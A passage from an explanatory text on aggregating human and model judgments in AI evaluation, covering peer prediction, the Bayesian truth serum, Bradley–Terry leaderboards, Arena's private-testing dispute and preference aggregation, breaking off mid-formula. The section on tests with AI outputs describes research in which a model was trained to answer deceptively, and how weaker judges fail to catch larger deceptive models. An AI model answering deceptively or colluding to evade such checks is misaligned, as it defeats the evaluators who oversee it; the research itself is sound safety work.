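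The improvement would probably be smaller in an ordinary evaluation. The capitals questions always named the state's most populous city, which is easy to mistake for the capital, and the researchers chose the general knowledge questions so that the majority would be wrong on about half. Still, the second question is easy to add when raters are checking facts, such as whether a draft keeps a deadline. The predictions become unwieldy for rankings, because five drafts have 120 possible orders. *Surprisingly Popular Voting Recovers Rankings, Surprisingly!* (2021) proposes asking raters to predict only the top choice or a single ranking.

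### The Bayesian truth serum

A rater who wants "no" to win can predict a very low share for it, which makes it look surprisingly popular. To discourage this, Prelec and colleagues suggest paying raters by the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Prelec had introduced in 2004 to elicit honest opinions. A rater $i$ who gives answer $k$ receives

$$\ln\frac{\bar{x}_k}{\bar{y}_k}+\alpha\sum_l \bar{x}_l\,\ln\frac{y_{il}}{\bar{x}_l}$$

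Here $\bar{x}_l$ is the share of raters who gave answer $l$, $y_{il}$ is the share that rater $i$ predicted, $\bar{y}_l$ is the geometric mean of those predictions across raters, and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. The first term rewards an answer that is more common than raters predicted. The second rewards accurate predictions and reaches its maximum of zero when the prediction is exactly right.

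In the landlord example, the geometric means are 0.869 for yes and 0.123 for no. With $\alpha=1$, each rater who said no earns $\ln(0.30/0.123)=0.89$ for the answer and loses 0.03 for the prediction. Each rater who said yes loses 0.22 for the answer and 0.15 for the prediction.

Raters don't know these results when they answer, so what matters is what they expect. Honesty is an *equilibrium*, meaning that no rater expects to gain by lying if everyone else is honest. The expected values of the first term are:

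| Rater's honest opinion | Expected score for "yes" | Expected score for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | +0.01 | −0.32 |
| No | −0.11 | +0.28 |

The intuition is that a person's own opinion is evidence about how common that opinion is. People who hold an opinion therefore expect it to be more common than other people do, so they expect the average prediction of how common it is to be too low.

The general argument uses Bayes' rule. Let $\omega$ be the true distribution of opinion and $j$ another rater's answer. If answers are independent given $\omega$, then

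$$\frac{p(k\mid\omega)}{p(k\mid j)}=\frac{p(\omega\mid k,j)}{p(\omega\mid j)}$$

With many honest raters, the first term of the score is the average logarithm of the left-hand side over the other raters. The right-hand side shows that answering $k$ therefore scores the same as claiming the beliefs about $\omega$ of someone who holds opinion $k$ and has learned $j$. Scoring people by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth is a *proper scoring rule*, which means that they expect to score highest by stating their real beliefs. Therefore, no answer can have a higher expected score than the honest one.

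This proof requires many raters who share the same beliefs about how opinions vary. The scheme is also hard to explain to raters, who may not believe that honesty benefits them. Lehmann (2024) reviewed the many mechanisms proposed since 2004 and suggests that simple, intuitive ones may be easier to test and apply.

### Peer prediction and its uninformative equilibrium

*Peer prediction* asks raters only for a rating, and the evaluator makes the predictions. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004) designed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for product reviews and similar ratings that nobody can check against an outcome.

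Paying raters for agreeing with each other, the obvious alternative, can reward lying. Suppose, adapting the paper's numbers, that half of all drafts are good, 85% of raters like a good draft, and 45% like a bad one. A rater who dislikes a draft should still think there is a 54% chance that the next rater will like it, so a rater paid for agreement earns more on average by saying "good".

Under peer prediction, the evaluator turns each rater's report into a forecast of another rater's report. A report of "good" becomes a forecast that the other rater has a 71% chance of saying "good", and a report of "bad" lowers that chance to 54%. The evaluator then pays the rater the logarithm of the probability forecast for the other rater's actual report. If the other rater is honest, the rater who dislikes the draft expects −0.69 for saying "bad" and −0.75 for saying "good", so the honest report has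 the higher expected payment.

But suppose everyone says "good" without reading anything. Each rater then earns $\ln 0.71=-0.34$, and one who switched to "bad" would earn $\ln 0.54=-0.62$. No rater gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium too. Raters also earn more this way than by rating honestly, which earns −0.63 on average, and it takes no effort.

Miller and colleagues suggest funding each rater's payment from another rater, so that raters can't all gain at once. They also suggest choosing the comparison rater at random after the ratings are in, and having an outside expert check suspicious patterns. Later schemes change the score to

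$$\ln P(\text{other's report}\mid\text{rater's report})-\ln P(\text{other's report})$$

If everyone always says "good", the other report can be predicted with certainty whether or not the rater's own report is known, so the score is zero. Honest raters in the example would score about 0.015 on average. The uninformative equilibrium still exists, but raters no longer score higher in it than they would by being honest.

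A positive score doesn't prove that raters judged quality, though. Two raters who only check a draft's length can score higher than two who read carefully and sometimes disagree.

### Tests on AI outputs

In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) used the later kind of score to evaluate language models. Several models answer a question. A separate, often much smaller "expert" model estimates how likely one model's answer is before and after seeing another's. An answer scores well if it makes the others easier to predict.

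The researchers used 37,079 questions with known answers and hid the answers from the scoring method. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to give deceptive answers, then retrained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores. The retraining recovered most of the lost accuracy, even when the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on the verdicts of a 7-billion-parameter LLM judge worked less well. In separate tests, LLM judges did worse than chance at detecting deception by models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the model was over 100 times larger than the expert.

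This is good evidence that the method can catch a deceptive model among honest ones. The main theorems don't cover models that collude, and the tests don't settle what happens when most models share the same false belief. Qiu and colleagues argue that a better-informed answer can still help predict other people's mistakes, just as somebody who solves a tricky problem can guess where others will go wrong. That depends on the expert recognising how the right answer relates to those mistakes.

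The surprisingly popular rule has done less well on panels of language models. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Ai, Pan and colleagues (2025) estimated predictions from how often the models gave the same answers across many questions, instead of asking the models for them. They prove that, in their setting, the correct answer's expected lead is no larger under this version of the rule than under majority vote. They attribute the weaker performance to language models having fewer systematic biases than human crowds, which is hard to reconcile with Kohli's results. A more likely reason is that averages over many questions can't show that a particular question misleads most raters, as the minority knew the Philadelphia question did. With two options and interchangeable models, this version always picks the majority answer.

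Ai and colleagues therefore propose an inverse version of the rule, as well as weights based on estimated accuracy. They report that both consistently beat majority vote on preference data, exam questions and a maternal health dataset. Their main proofs assume independent errors, but they also extend the theory to cases without that assumption. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) tried a different variant that uses three models' predictions of one another's marks, but treats the results as exploratory.

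Other researchers measure shared information directly. One method in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) has a language model decide whether two responses come from the same source. If it labeled 90% of same-source pairs and 30% of mismatched pairs as "same", the score would be 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6. The method needs only yes/no decisions, so it works with models whose probabilities aren't available.

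*Evaluating LLM-Contaminated Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (2025) scores human raters who may be copying a chatbot. It counts only the information their labels share with each other beyond what a language model's answer already predicts. But on preference data, the information that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answers shared with other models' answers still measured between 0.06 and 0.20 after this correction, compared with 0.05 for random labels. A panel in which most raters copied chatbots might therefore still look informative.

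### What the raters have to know

The surprisingly popular rule depends on raters having a fair idea of how others vote when an answer is true and when it is false. If they have no idea and predict an even split, the result moves back towards the majority vote. In the original peer-prediction method, the evaluator has to estimate these voting frequencies from past ratings. Raters' private knowledge about each other can also distort their ratings. In an example from Miller and colleagues, an employee who can guess what the boss will say reports that guess instead of an honest opinion.

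The surprisingly popular rule also assumes that a correct answer exists. If the question is "Which draft would you rather send?", a surprisingly popular answer shows only that a preference is more common than people thought. The truth serum and peer prediction can encourage raters to state such preferences honestly, but they don't determine whose preference to follow.

Even when there is a correct answer, at least some raters need evidence of it. Prelec and colleagues acknowledge that the answer that best fits misleading evidence may be wrong. Suppose the evaluator shows raters draft X without the original email. The raters can't tell whether the user had set a deadline, so their votes and predictions would follow the same pattern whether or not there was one. Any rule that uses only this information would be equally likely to approve the draft in both cases. The evaluator has to show raters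 the original email or ask someone who has read it.

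## Turning pairwise choices into scores and rankings

An evaluator comparing two email assistants can ask raters "Which draft would you rather send?" and count the votes. With three or more assistants, the votes give a win rate for each pair, and the evaluator has to turn these rates into one score per assistant. Averaging each assistant's win rates is unfair if some assistants faced stronger opponents.

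### The Bradley–Terry model

The usual solution is the *Bradley–Terry model*, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each system one number, its strength, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the gap between their strengths $a$ and $b$:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b)}}$$

When two systems have equal strengths, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. A gap of 1 gives the stronger system a 73% chance, and a gap of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Adding the same amount to every strength leaves these chances unchanged, so the evaluator fixes one system's strength, often at 0.

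Suppose raters compare each pair of three assistants 100 times.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first | Wins the fitted model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 61 |
| A against C | 80 | 79 |
| B against C | 70 | 71 |

The best-fitting strengths are those that make the observed votes most probable. At that point, each system's predicted total of wins equals its actual total, which is 140 for A, 110 for B and 50 for C. To find the strengths by hand, write $w_A = e^a$, so that A beats B with probability $w_A/(w_A+w_B)$. Start with every $w$ at 1 and repeatedly calculate

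$$w_A \leftarrow \frac{140}{\dfrac{100}{w_A+w_B}+\dfrac{100}{w_A+w_C}}$$

and the matching formulas for B and C, using the old values on the right. The first round gives 1.40, 1.10 and 0.50, and the second gives 1.51, 1.07 and 0.43. After about ten rounds the ratios settle at 3.79 to 2.43 to 1. Taking logarithms gives strengths of 1.33, 0.89 and 0.

Leaderboards usually convert strengths into points on the scale that Arpad Elo devised for chess, where

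$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+10^{-(R_A-R_B)/400}}$$

One unit of strength is $400/\ln 10$, or 173.7 points. If C has 1,000 points, B has 1,155 and A has 1,231. With a 100-point gap, the higher-rated system wins 64% of the time. With a 10-point gap, it wins 51% of the time, and few users would notice the difference between the two systems.

Chess ratings also change after every game, in proportion to the difference between the actual and the expected result. That suits players who improve with practice, but a fixed version of a language model doesn't improve, and scores updated this way depend on the order of the votes. Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil (2024), in *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, explain that such scores never settle on the true strengths, while scores fitted to all the votes at once do, provided that true strengths exist.

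### Reward models use the same formula

The reward models that developers use to train language models are usually Bradley–Terry models too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) derives the standard training loss from the same likelihood:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \log \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_n^{\text{chosen}}-r_n^{\text{rejected}})}}$$

Here $r$ is the score that a neural network assigns to a response for a particular request, so each response has its own strength. The loss for a pair is 0.31 if the network scores the chosen response one unit above the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores it one unit below. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's.

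According to the guide, this formula assumes that preferences aren't circular, that one number captures everything that matters, that only the difference between two scores affects the choice, and that the choice doesn't depend on who the rater is. The guide adds that these assumptions often fail. Like a forced-choice split, a reward score also doesn't show whether the raters were flexible or divided, or whose values it reflects.

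Errors in scores do more damage in training than on a leaderboard. If raters favour long answers out of habit, a leaderboard ranks a wordy system too high, but the next system trained with a reward model fitted to their choices becomes wordy itself.

### Ties, pairings and repeat voters

Suppose A wins 45 comparisons against B, loses 25 and ties 30. If each tie counts as half a win, A has 60% of the wins and leads by 70 Elo points. If the evaluator drops the ties, A has 64% of the wins and leads by 102 points. Scores that handle ties differently are therefore not comparable.

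Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, question whether a tie means that two systems are equally good. They used votes from Chatbot Arena (now Arena), a public website where anyone can enter a prompt and vote between two anonymous models' answers. About 30–40% of the votes were ties. Ties were 37% more likely on prompts that GPT-4.1 rated very easy, but hardly more common between models with similar ratings. Ignoring ties when updating the ratings slightly improved predictions of later votes. For Bradley–Terry on one dataset, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%.

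The pairings have to connect every system to every other, directly or through shared opponents. A system that beats all its opponents has no finite strength estimate, so it has to be compared with tougher ones. Close contests are also more informative, because the information in one vote is proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the favourite's probability of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match and 0.09 when the favourite wins 90% of the time.

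If the statistical model is right, uneven pairing affects only the precision of the scores. But if A does unusually badly against B, A's score depends on how often the two meet. Since July 2025, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the site has given less weight to votes from more frequent pairings. Reweighting can't supply votes for pairings that never took place, such as a new model against one the site retired years ago.

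The standard fit also treats every vote as independent, so one person who dislikes bullets and votes 50 times counts as 50 people. An evaluator can cap votes per person or give each person the same total weight. Arena's *FAQ* says visitors may vote as often as they like. The site has removed voters with statistically anomalous patterns since September 2025, and it limits repeats of the most common prompts, which cuts about 10% of votes. But someone who votes often and sincerely but has unusual tastes would probably pass both filters.

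### Adjusting for length and style

Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add style to the model as if it were another competitor:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-b+\gamma z)}}, \qquad z = \frac{\text{length}_A-\text{length}_B}{\text{length}_A+\text{length}_B}$$

The fit estimates $\gamma$, the effect of length, together with the strengths. Li and colleagues added similar terms for headers, bold text and lists, and found that length mattered most. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose.

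The adjustment can go wrong for the landlord email. Draft Y has 120 words and draft X has 80, so $z$ is 0.2 in Y's favour. If $\gamma$ were 1, the model would attribute 35 points of Y's advantage to length. But some of Y's extra words give the deadline, and raters may prefer Y because of it. Li and colleagues acknowledge that longer answers can also be better, and they propose randomised trials to separate the effects of length and quality.

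What to adjust for is also unsettled. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* adds emoji and emotional tone. When LMArena noticed in August 2025 that style had different effects on search answers, it went back to the unadjusted model as the default for its search leaderboard. Publishing both adjusted and unadjusted scores is safest, because style is part of what users have to read.

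### Confidence intervals by resampling

The standard way to measure the uncertainty in the scores is the *bootstrap*:

1. Draw 300 votes at random from the 300 in the table, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Fit the model to the new sample and record the gap between A and B.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the gaps.

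For the three assistants, A's lead over B is 77 points, with an interval of roughly 18 to 136. Even with 300 votes, A's true win rate against B could plausibly be anywhere from 53% to 69%. If people voted several times each, the evaluator should draw people instead of votes and keep each person's votes together, or the interval will be too narrow.

Arena computed its intervals with the bootstrap until July 2025, when it switched to a formula that gives nearly identical intervals with much less computation. Since November 2025 it has also published a "rank spread", the range from a model's best possible rank to its worst. The best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above that model's interval. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose interval reaches above the bottom of that model's interval.

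In November 2026, the top three models on a version of Arena's text leaderboard that leaves out ties scored 1,550 ± 13, 1,547 ± 7 and 1,533 ± 8. The third model's interval reaches up to 1,541 and overlaps both of the others, so its range of possible ranks includes first place. Comparing intervals this way is cautious. If the errors are independent, the margin on the 17-point gap between first and third is about 15 points, so the first model is probably better than the third.

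Rankings in smaller categories are much less certain. In LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025), the top model for French in December 2025 had 377 votes, a margin of error of 33 points and a rank spread of 1 to 23.

### Checking whether one strength per system is enough

Suppose raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each by 70 votes to 30. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) explains that such circles arise when different attributes dominate different comparisons. For instance, length might decide between A and B, while tone decides between B and C. Each system wins 100 votes in total, so the model ranks all three as tied and predicts a 50 to 50 split in every pair, although the actual split was 70 to 30.

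Comparing predicted with observed win rates reveals the problem. For each pair with $n$ votes, calculate

$$\text{residual} = \frac{\text{observed rate}-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}}$$

where $p$ is the predicted rate. In the circular example, each residual is $0.20/0.05 = 4$, far beyond the 2 or so that chance would often produce. In the original table, no residual exceeds 0.3.

*Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) adds a test that compares the model's predictions with those from each pair's raw win rate, using votes that were left out of the fit. In the circular example, the average loss per vote would be about 0.69 for Bradley–Terry and 0.61 for the raw rates, so the single strengths lose real information. If the misfit persists, the evaluator should publish the table of win rates and not present the scores as one true order.

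These checks need at least three systems. With two, the model has one score gap to fit to one win rate, so it always fits perfectly. Three systems have three win rates and two gaps, which leaves one rate to test the model against, and ten systems have 45 win rates and nine gaps, which leaves 36.

The checks can also miss that a system's strength varies with the request. Suppose A beats B on 80% of short emails but only 30% of long ones. A wins 55% of the votes and ranks first if half the emails are short, but wins only 40% and ranks second if a fifth are. The model fits each batch perfectly, so the evaluator has to split the votes by type of email to see the difference. Arena's mix of prompts shifted in a similar way in May 2026, when it began counting votes from battles inside ordinary chats, where prompts tend to be longer and harder.

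### How few votes can change the leader

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, searched for the smallest set of votes whose removal would change which model ranks first. Their method estimates each vote's influence on the gap between two models' scores, removes the most influential votes and refits the scores to confirm that the ranking changes. It can miss a smaller set, but it doesn't report false changes.

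| Source of the comparisons | Total | Dropped to change the leader | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball games | 109,892 | 17 | 0.015% |
| WebDev Arena | 10,501 | 18 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 | 2.74% |

On Chatbot Arena, dropping two votes made two preview versions of GPT-4 swap places. Both votes were upsets, in which one of these models had lost to a model ranked 43rd or 45th. Upsets have the most influence because a vote pulls on a score in proportion to how surprising the result is. If a system has a 95% chance of winning, a loss pulls on its score 19 times as hard as a win.

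Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench's ranking was harder to change because experts judged carefully designed questions. But MT-Bench also had only six models, and they found that larger gaps between scores make a ranking harder to change, so the experts may matter less than they suggest.

Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, found that changing randomly chosen votes barely affected the overall ranking, so the result doesn't mean that a few random bad votes would change the leader. When they required the new order to hold outside the confidence intervals, it took 13 times as many targeted changes on average. The two GPT-4 versions were practically tied, as a reader would already have suspected from the intervals. Someone trying to manipulate the ranking might still need very few votes, since reversing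 three well-chosen ones was enough to change the leader in the same Chatbot Arena data.

### The dispute over private testing

Resampling can't correct for results that a company chose not to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million Chatbot Arena votes and 243 models. They found that some companies had tested many versions privately and published only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions in one month before it released Llama 4.

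A company would gain an advantage even by submitting identical versions and keeping the highest score, because the highest of several noisy scores is usually too high. With ten copies and a standard error of 10 points each, the highest score would be about 15 points too high on average.

In its reply, Arena objected that a simulated boost of more than 100 points came from an arbitrarily chosen spread of scores. It put the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. That is plausible if the versions' scores differ only by chance. A model with about 3,000 votes now has a margin of error of around 13 points, which implies a boost of about 15 points for the best of 50 identical copies. But if the versions really differ, new votes won't remove the advantage of the one Arena's voters like best. Arena regards finding that version as a benefit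 of testing, while Singh and colleagues see a risk that companies will tune their models to the site.

They also found that access to Arena data was unequal. Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of it, while 83 open-weight models combined had received 29.7%. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built from Arena prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge. Because of these limits, the experiment can't reliably show how much the data would raise a model's leaderboard score, but it is good evidence that the data helps on similar prompts. Both sides have an interest in the outcome, since several of the critics worked at Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard, and Arena sells evaluations to AI companies.

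Arena has since adopted some of the critics' proposals. In its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, Arena promises to publish a list of retired models. It also marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. The critics' first recommendation was to publish every score, but companies can still test several versions privately and withdraw them.

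Arena still computes its scores by fitting a Bradley–Terry model with extra terms for style. In May 2026 it added two more terms for votes from ordinary chats, where voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier replies.

On November 22, 2026, the text leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. Gemini 4 Carbon led with 1,527 points. Its seven-point lead over the next model corresponds to winning 51% of their contests, and its 34-point lead over the model in 15th place corresponds to winning 55%. With gaps that small, a company choosing an email assistant should give more weight to price and to a trial on its own users' emails than to rank.

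## Combining raters who want different things

Suppose 100 raters judge whether each of several hundred shortened emails to a landlord is good. Seventy call a draft good if it is short, and thirty call it good if it keeps everything the landlord needs to know. The two standards lead to the same rating on 60% of drafts. All the raters are equally careful, applying their own standard correctly 90% of the time.

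The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates true labels and raters' error rates together, allows only one true label per draft. It fits these ratings best when the true labels follow the larger group's standard. The seventy then seem to be right 90% of the time and the thirty only 58% of the time ($0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1$), little better than chance. If a draft is short but leaves something out, about 66 raters will call it good and 34 will call it bad. When half of all drafts are good, the model's odds that this one is good are roughly $10^{50}$ to 1. More raters in the same proportions would make the odds more extreme.

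An evaluator who drops raters with low estimated accuracy would therefore drop the people who care about deadlines. The evaluator can check for this by measuring how often the low-accuracy raters agree with one another. If the thirty were careless and right 58% of the time, they would agree on about 51% of drafts, but they agree on 82%. Raters who look unreliable but agree that often probably share a standard, or at least a misunderstanding, and the evaluator should read the drafts on which they differ from everyone else.

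Classifiers trained on majority labels also overlook raters who disagree with the majority. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work in which a toxic-comment classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels, on a measure where 0.5 is chance. Its score fell to 0.73 when the researchers also counted the labels of people outside the majority.

### Fitting one score to mixed raters

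Leaderboards and reward models don't estimate raters' accuracy, but they also combine everyone's choices into one score per option. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what that score means when the data have *hidden context*. Hidden context is anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the data used to fit the score, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater followed.

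If raters compare every pair of options equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks the options by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons an option wins against the others. This happens because the fit makes each option's predicted number of wins equal its actual number. With equal numbers of comparisons, a higher strength always means more predicted wins, so the option with the most actual wins gets the highest strength.

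For example, draft A of the landlord email is the shortest but omits the deadline. Drafts B and C both include it, and C is longer than B. The 60% of raters who want brevity rank the drafts A, B, C. The other 40% care most about including the deadline, then about brevity, so they rank them B, C, A.

| Draft | Against A | Against B | Against C | Mean win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
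| B | 0.4 | – | 1.0 | 0.7 |
| C | 0.4 | 0 | – | 0.2 |

B comes first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. The fitted strengths predict that 58% would prefer B to A, when only 40% do. B is still a defensible choice, because nobody ranks it last and 40% rank A last. But the company would be wrong to say that most people prefer B to A.

The order can change if raters compare some pairs more often than others. If they compared A with B ten times as often as the other pairs, the same fit would put A first. Raters can also change the order by misreporting their preferences. If just over a third of A's supporters claimed to prefer C to B, B's mean win rate would fall below 0.6 and A would win. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that people who rate AI outputs have an incentive to misreport in this way, as voters do in a Borda election.

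### Comparisons hide how much people care

Suppose 55% of users gain 1 unit of benefit from draft A and nothing from B, while 45% gain 5 units from B and nothing from A. A wins the vote by 55 to 45, but the average benefit is 0.55 units from A and 2.25 from B.

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from high-income families. Those users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Training on their comparisons makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, which helps most users slightly but seriously harms the students who need the money.

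Collecting more votes can't solve this. In the email example, if the 45% gained only 1 unit from B, every vote would stay the same, but A would have the higher average benefit. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons may not reveal which option is best on average. The fitted ranking matches the ranking by average benefit if hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every option. That assumption is plausible for careless mistakes but not for the Pell Grant example, where the disagreement depends on income.

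Asking raters for scores records some information about how strongly they care. In a study described on OpenAI's alignment blog, participants rated criteria for a response from −10 to 10, with the size of the number showing how much they cared. But one person's 10 may reflect no stronger a preference than another's 5, and someone who wants more influence can give 10s to everything. An evaluator also has to decide whether intensity should count at all. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that favouring the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

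### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that the trouble isn't peculiar to the Borda count. His theorem covers any rule that turns the rankings of two or more people, over three or more options, into a group ranking. In its usual modern form, it says that no rule can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule gives a complete ranking, without circles, for every possible combination of individual rankings.
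- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking puts that option higher.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people order those two.
- No single person's preferences always determine the group's.

The Borda count breaks the third condition. If raters compare only A and B, A wins. Adding C, which nobody ranks first, puts B ahead, so an evaluator can change the winner by changing which other outputs are in the test. Deciding each pair by majority vote meets that condition but can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

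There are ways around the theorem. Majority votes can't form a cycle if every rater has an ideal length and judges drafts only by how close they are to it. The theorem also applies only to rankings, so a rule that uses how strongly raters feel can avoid it if different raters' scores are comparable.

### How much satisfaction comparisons can lose

Arrow's theorem doesn't say how bad the results can be. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this by *distortion*:

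$$\text{distortion} = \frac{\text{average utility of the best possible choice}}{\text{average utility of the method's choice}}$$

Distortion is calculated for the worst case over all possible populations, so a distortion of 2 means that the method may deliver only half the average utility it could have delivered. In the model, every person has a utility $u$ between 0 and 1 for each response. They choose between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula, with $\beta u$ as each response's score. A higher $\beta$ means that people more reliably choose the response they value more. At $\beta=5$, a person who values one response at 1 and another at 0 picks the first 99.3% of the time.

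Noise in people's choices reveals something about intensity, because people choose more consistently when they care more. However, a choice can't become much more consistent than 99.3%, so very strong preferences look like fairly strong ones. Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

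when there are many responses. This is about 2.5 at $\beta=5$ and 5 at $\beta=10$.

The proof uses a small group with intense preferences. At $\beta=5$, suppose 20% of people value one special response at 1 and all others at 0. The remaining 80% value the special response at 0 and all others at 0.1. People then split almost exactly 50/50 on every pair, so you can't tell from the votes which response is special. Yet the special response has an average utility of 0.20, compared with 0.08 for each of the others.

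The size of the loss also depends on the method. The standard training method, which fits one reward score and then maximises it, chooses the Borda winner if nothing else constrains it. Its distortion at $\beta=5$ is between 2.5 and 6.4. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a mix of responses that no other mix would beat on average in head-to-head votes, and its distortion matches the theoretical minimum. For the three drafts, this method would always choose A.

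In practice, developers also keep the trained model close to the original one. Under that constraint, the standard method's distortion can grow exponentially with $\beta$. This happens when most comparisons involve a response that the trained model can hardly ever give. The other responses' scores then depend on how often people chose them over that response, which is a poor guide to which of them people prefer. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee under this constraint.

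Gölz and colleagues apply their results to Chatbot Arena, since its leaderboard also fits one score per model. In the worst case, when $\beta$ is large, the top-ranked model could be about $\beta$ times less useful to the average user than another model on the list, and for some patterns of pairing the gap has no limit. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. The highest distortion in any group averaged only 1.28 under Nash learning.

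### Reporting the spread or the groups

The simplest alternative is to report how raters split instead of combining their ratings. For the three drafts, the evaluator would report that 60% of raters rank A first and 40% rank it last. This keeps the disagreement visible, but somebody still has to choose the assistant's default.

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a version for reward models. Their method estimates an average score $\mu$ and a spread $\sigma$ for each response, using

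$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_a-\mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2+\sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A large $\sigma$ suggests that people disagree about the response for reasons missing from the data.

The researchers tested the method on a dataset in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. The responses explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data and 77% for the harmlessness data, but only 53% when the researchers mixed the two. The method therefore detected the mixture without being given the instructions each rater had followed.

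The researchers also used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer above the safe one on 25.1% of them. One version of the new method cut this to 13.4% by penalising responses with a large spread. Without the penalty, the figure was 32.1%. With it, the method's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66.2%, against 68.2% for the ordinary model. Penalising disputed responses makes sense when some of them are dangerous, but it would also count against a religious reply to the grieving user just because secular raters dislike it.

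A spread doesn't show who disagrees, so an evaluator may want to report separate scores for different groups. This requires information about the raters and many raters in each group, since a share near 50% from a group of 50 people has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. The groups also have to want different things. Bautista, Sparkman and Schapiro (2026), in *Public Comfort and Concern with Artificial Intelligence*, found that differences between 29 countries accounted for only about 5–7% of the variation in people's attitudes. The survey asked about job losses, driverless cars and robotic surgery, so the figure may differ for chatbot replies, but it is a good reason not to treat a national average as what people in that country want. For the landlord email, grouping raters by whether they have had to chase a repair would probably be more useful than grouping them by country.

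### Choosing a panel

Jury learning, the method Gordon and colleagues developed, makes the evaluator choose explicitly whose opinions count:

1. Train a model to predict how each individual rater would label a new item, using the item's text, the rater's past labels and the groups the rater belongs to.
2. Specify a panel, for example 12 seats with six for tenants and six for landlords.
3. Fill the seats with randomly chosen raters who match, predict their ratings and average them.
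4. Repeat this with many random panels, then report the median result and how often the panels came to different decisions.

The researchers used the same toxicity data as Pandita and colleagues, in which two raters disagreed about whether a comment was toxic 35.9% of the time. They asked 18 moderators of online communities to design panels. Compared with the dataset's original raters, these panels had 2.9 times the share of non-White people and 31.5 times the share of non-binary people. Using these panels changed 14% of the decisions.

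That figure shows that the choice of panel matters, not that the new decisions were better. The panel's votes are also predictions, which missed individual raters' scores by an average of 0.62 points on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 1.05 points for a standard model that gives everyone the same answer. Averaging over a panel won't remove the error if the model consistently misjudges a whole group. Jury learning also isn't neutral, because whoever assigns the seats can decide the result.

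### Requiring agreement between camps

Community Notes, a system on the social network X (formerly Twitter), shows a note under a misleading post only if people who usually disagree both find the note helpful. Volunteers write the notes and rate one another's. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, which was the system's original name, predict rater $u$'s rating of note $n$ as

$$\hat r_{un}=\mu+i_u+i_n+f_u f_n$$

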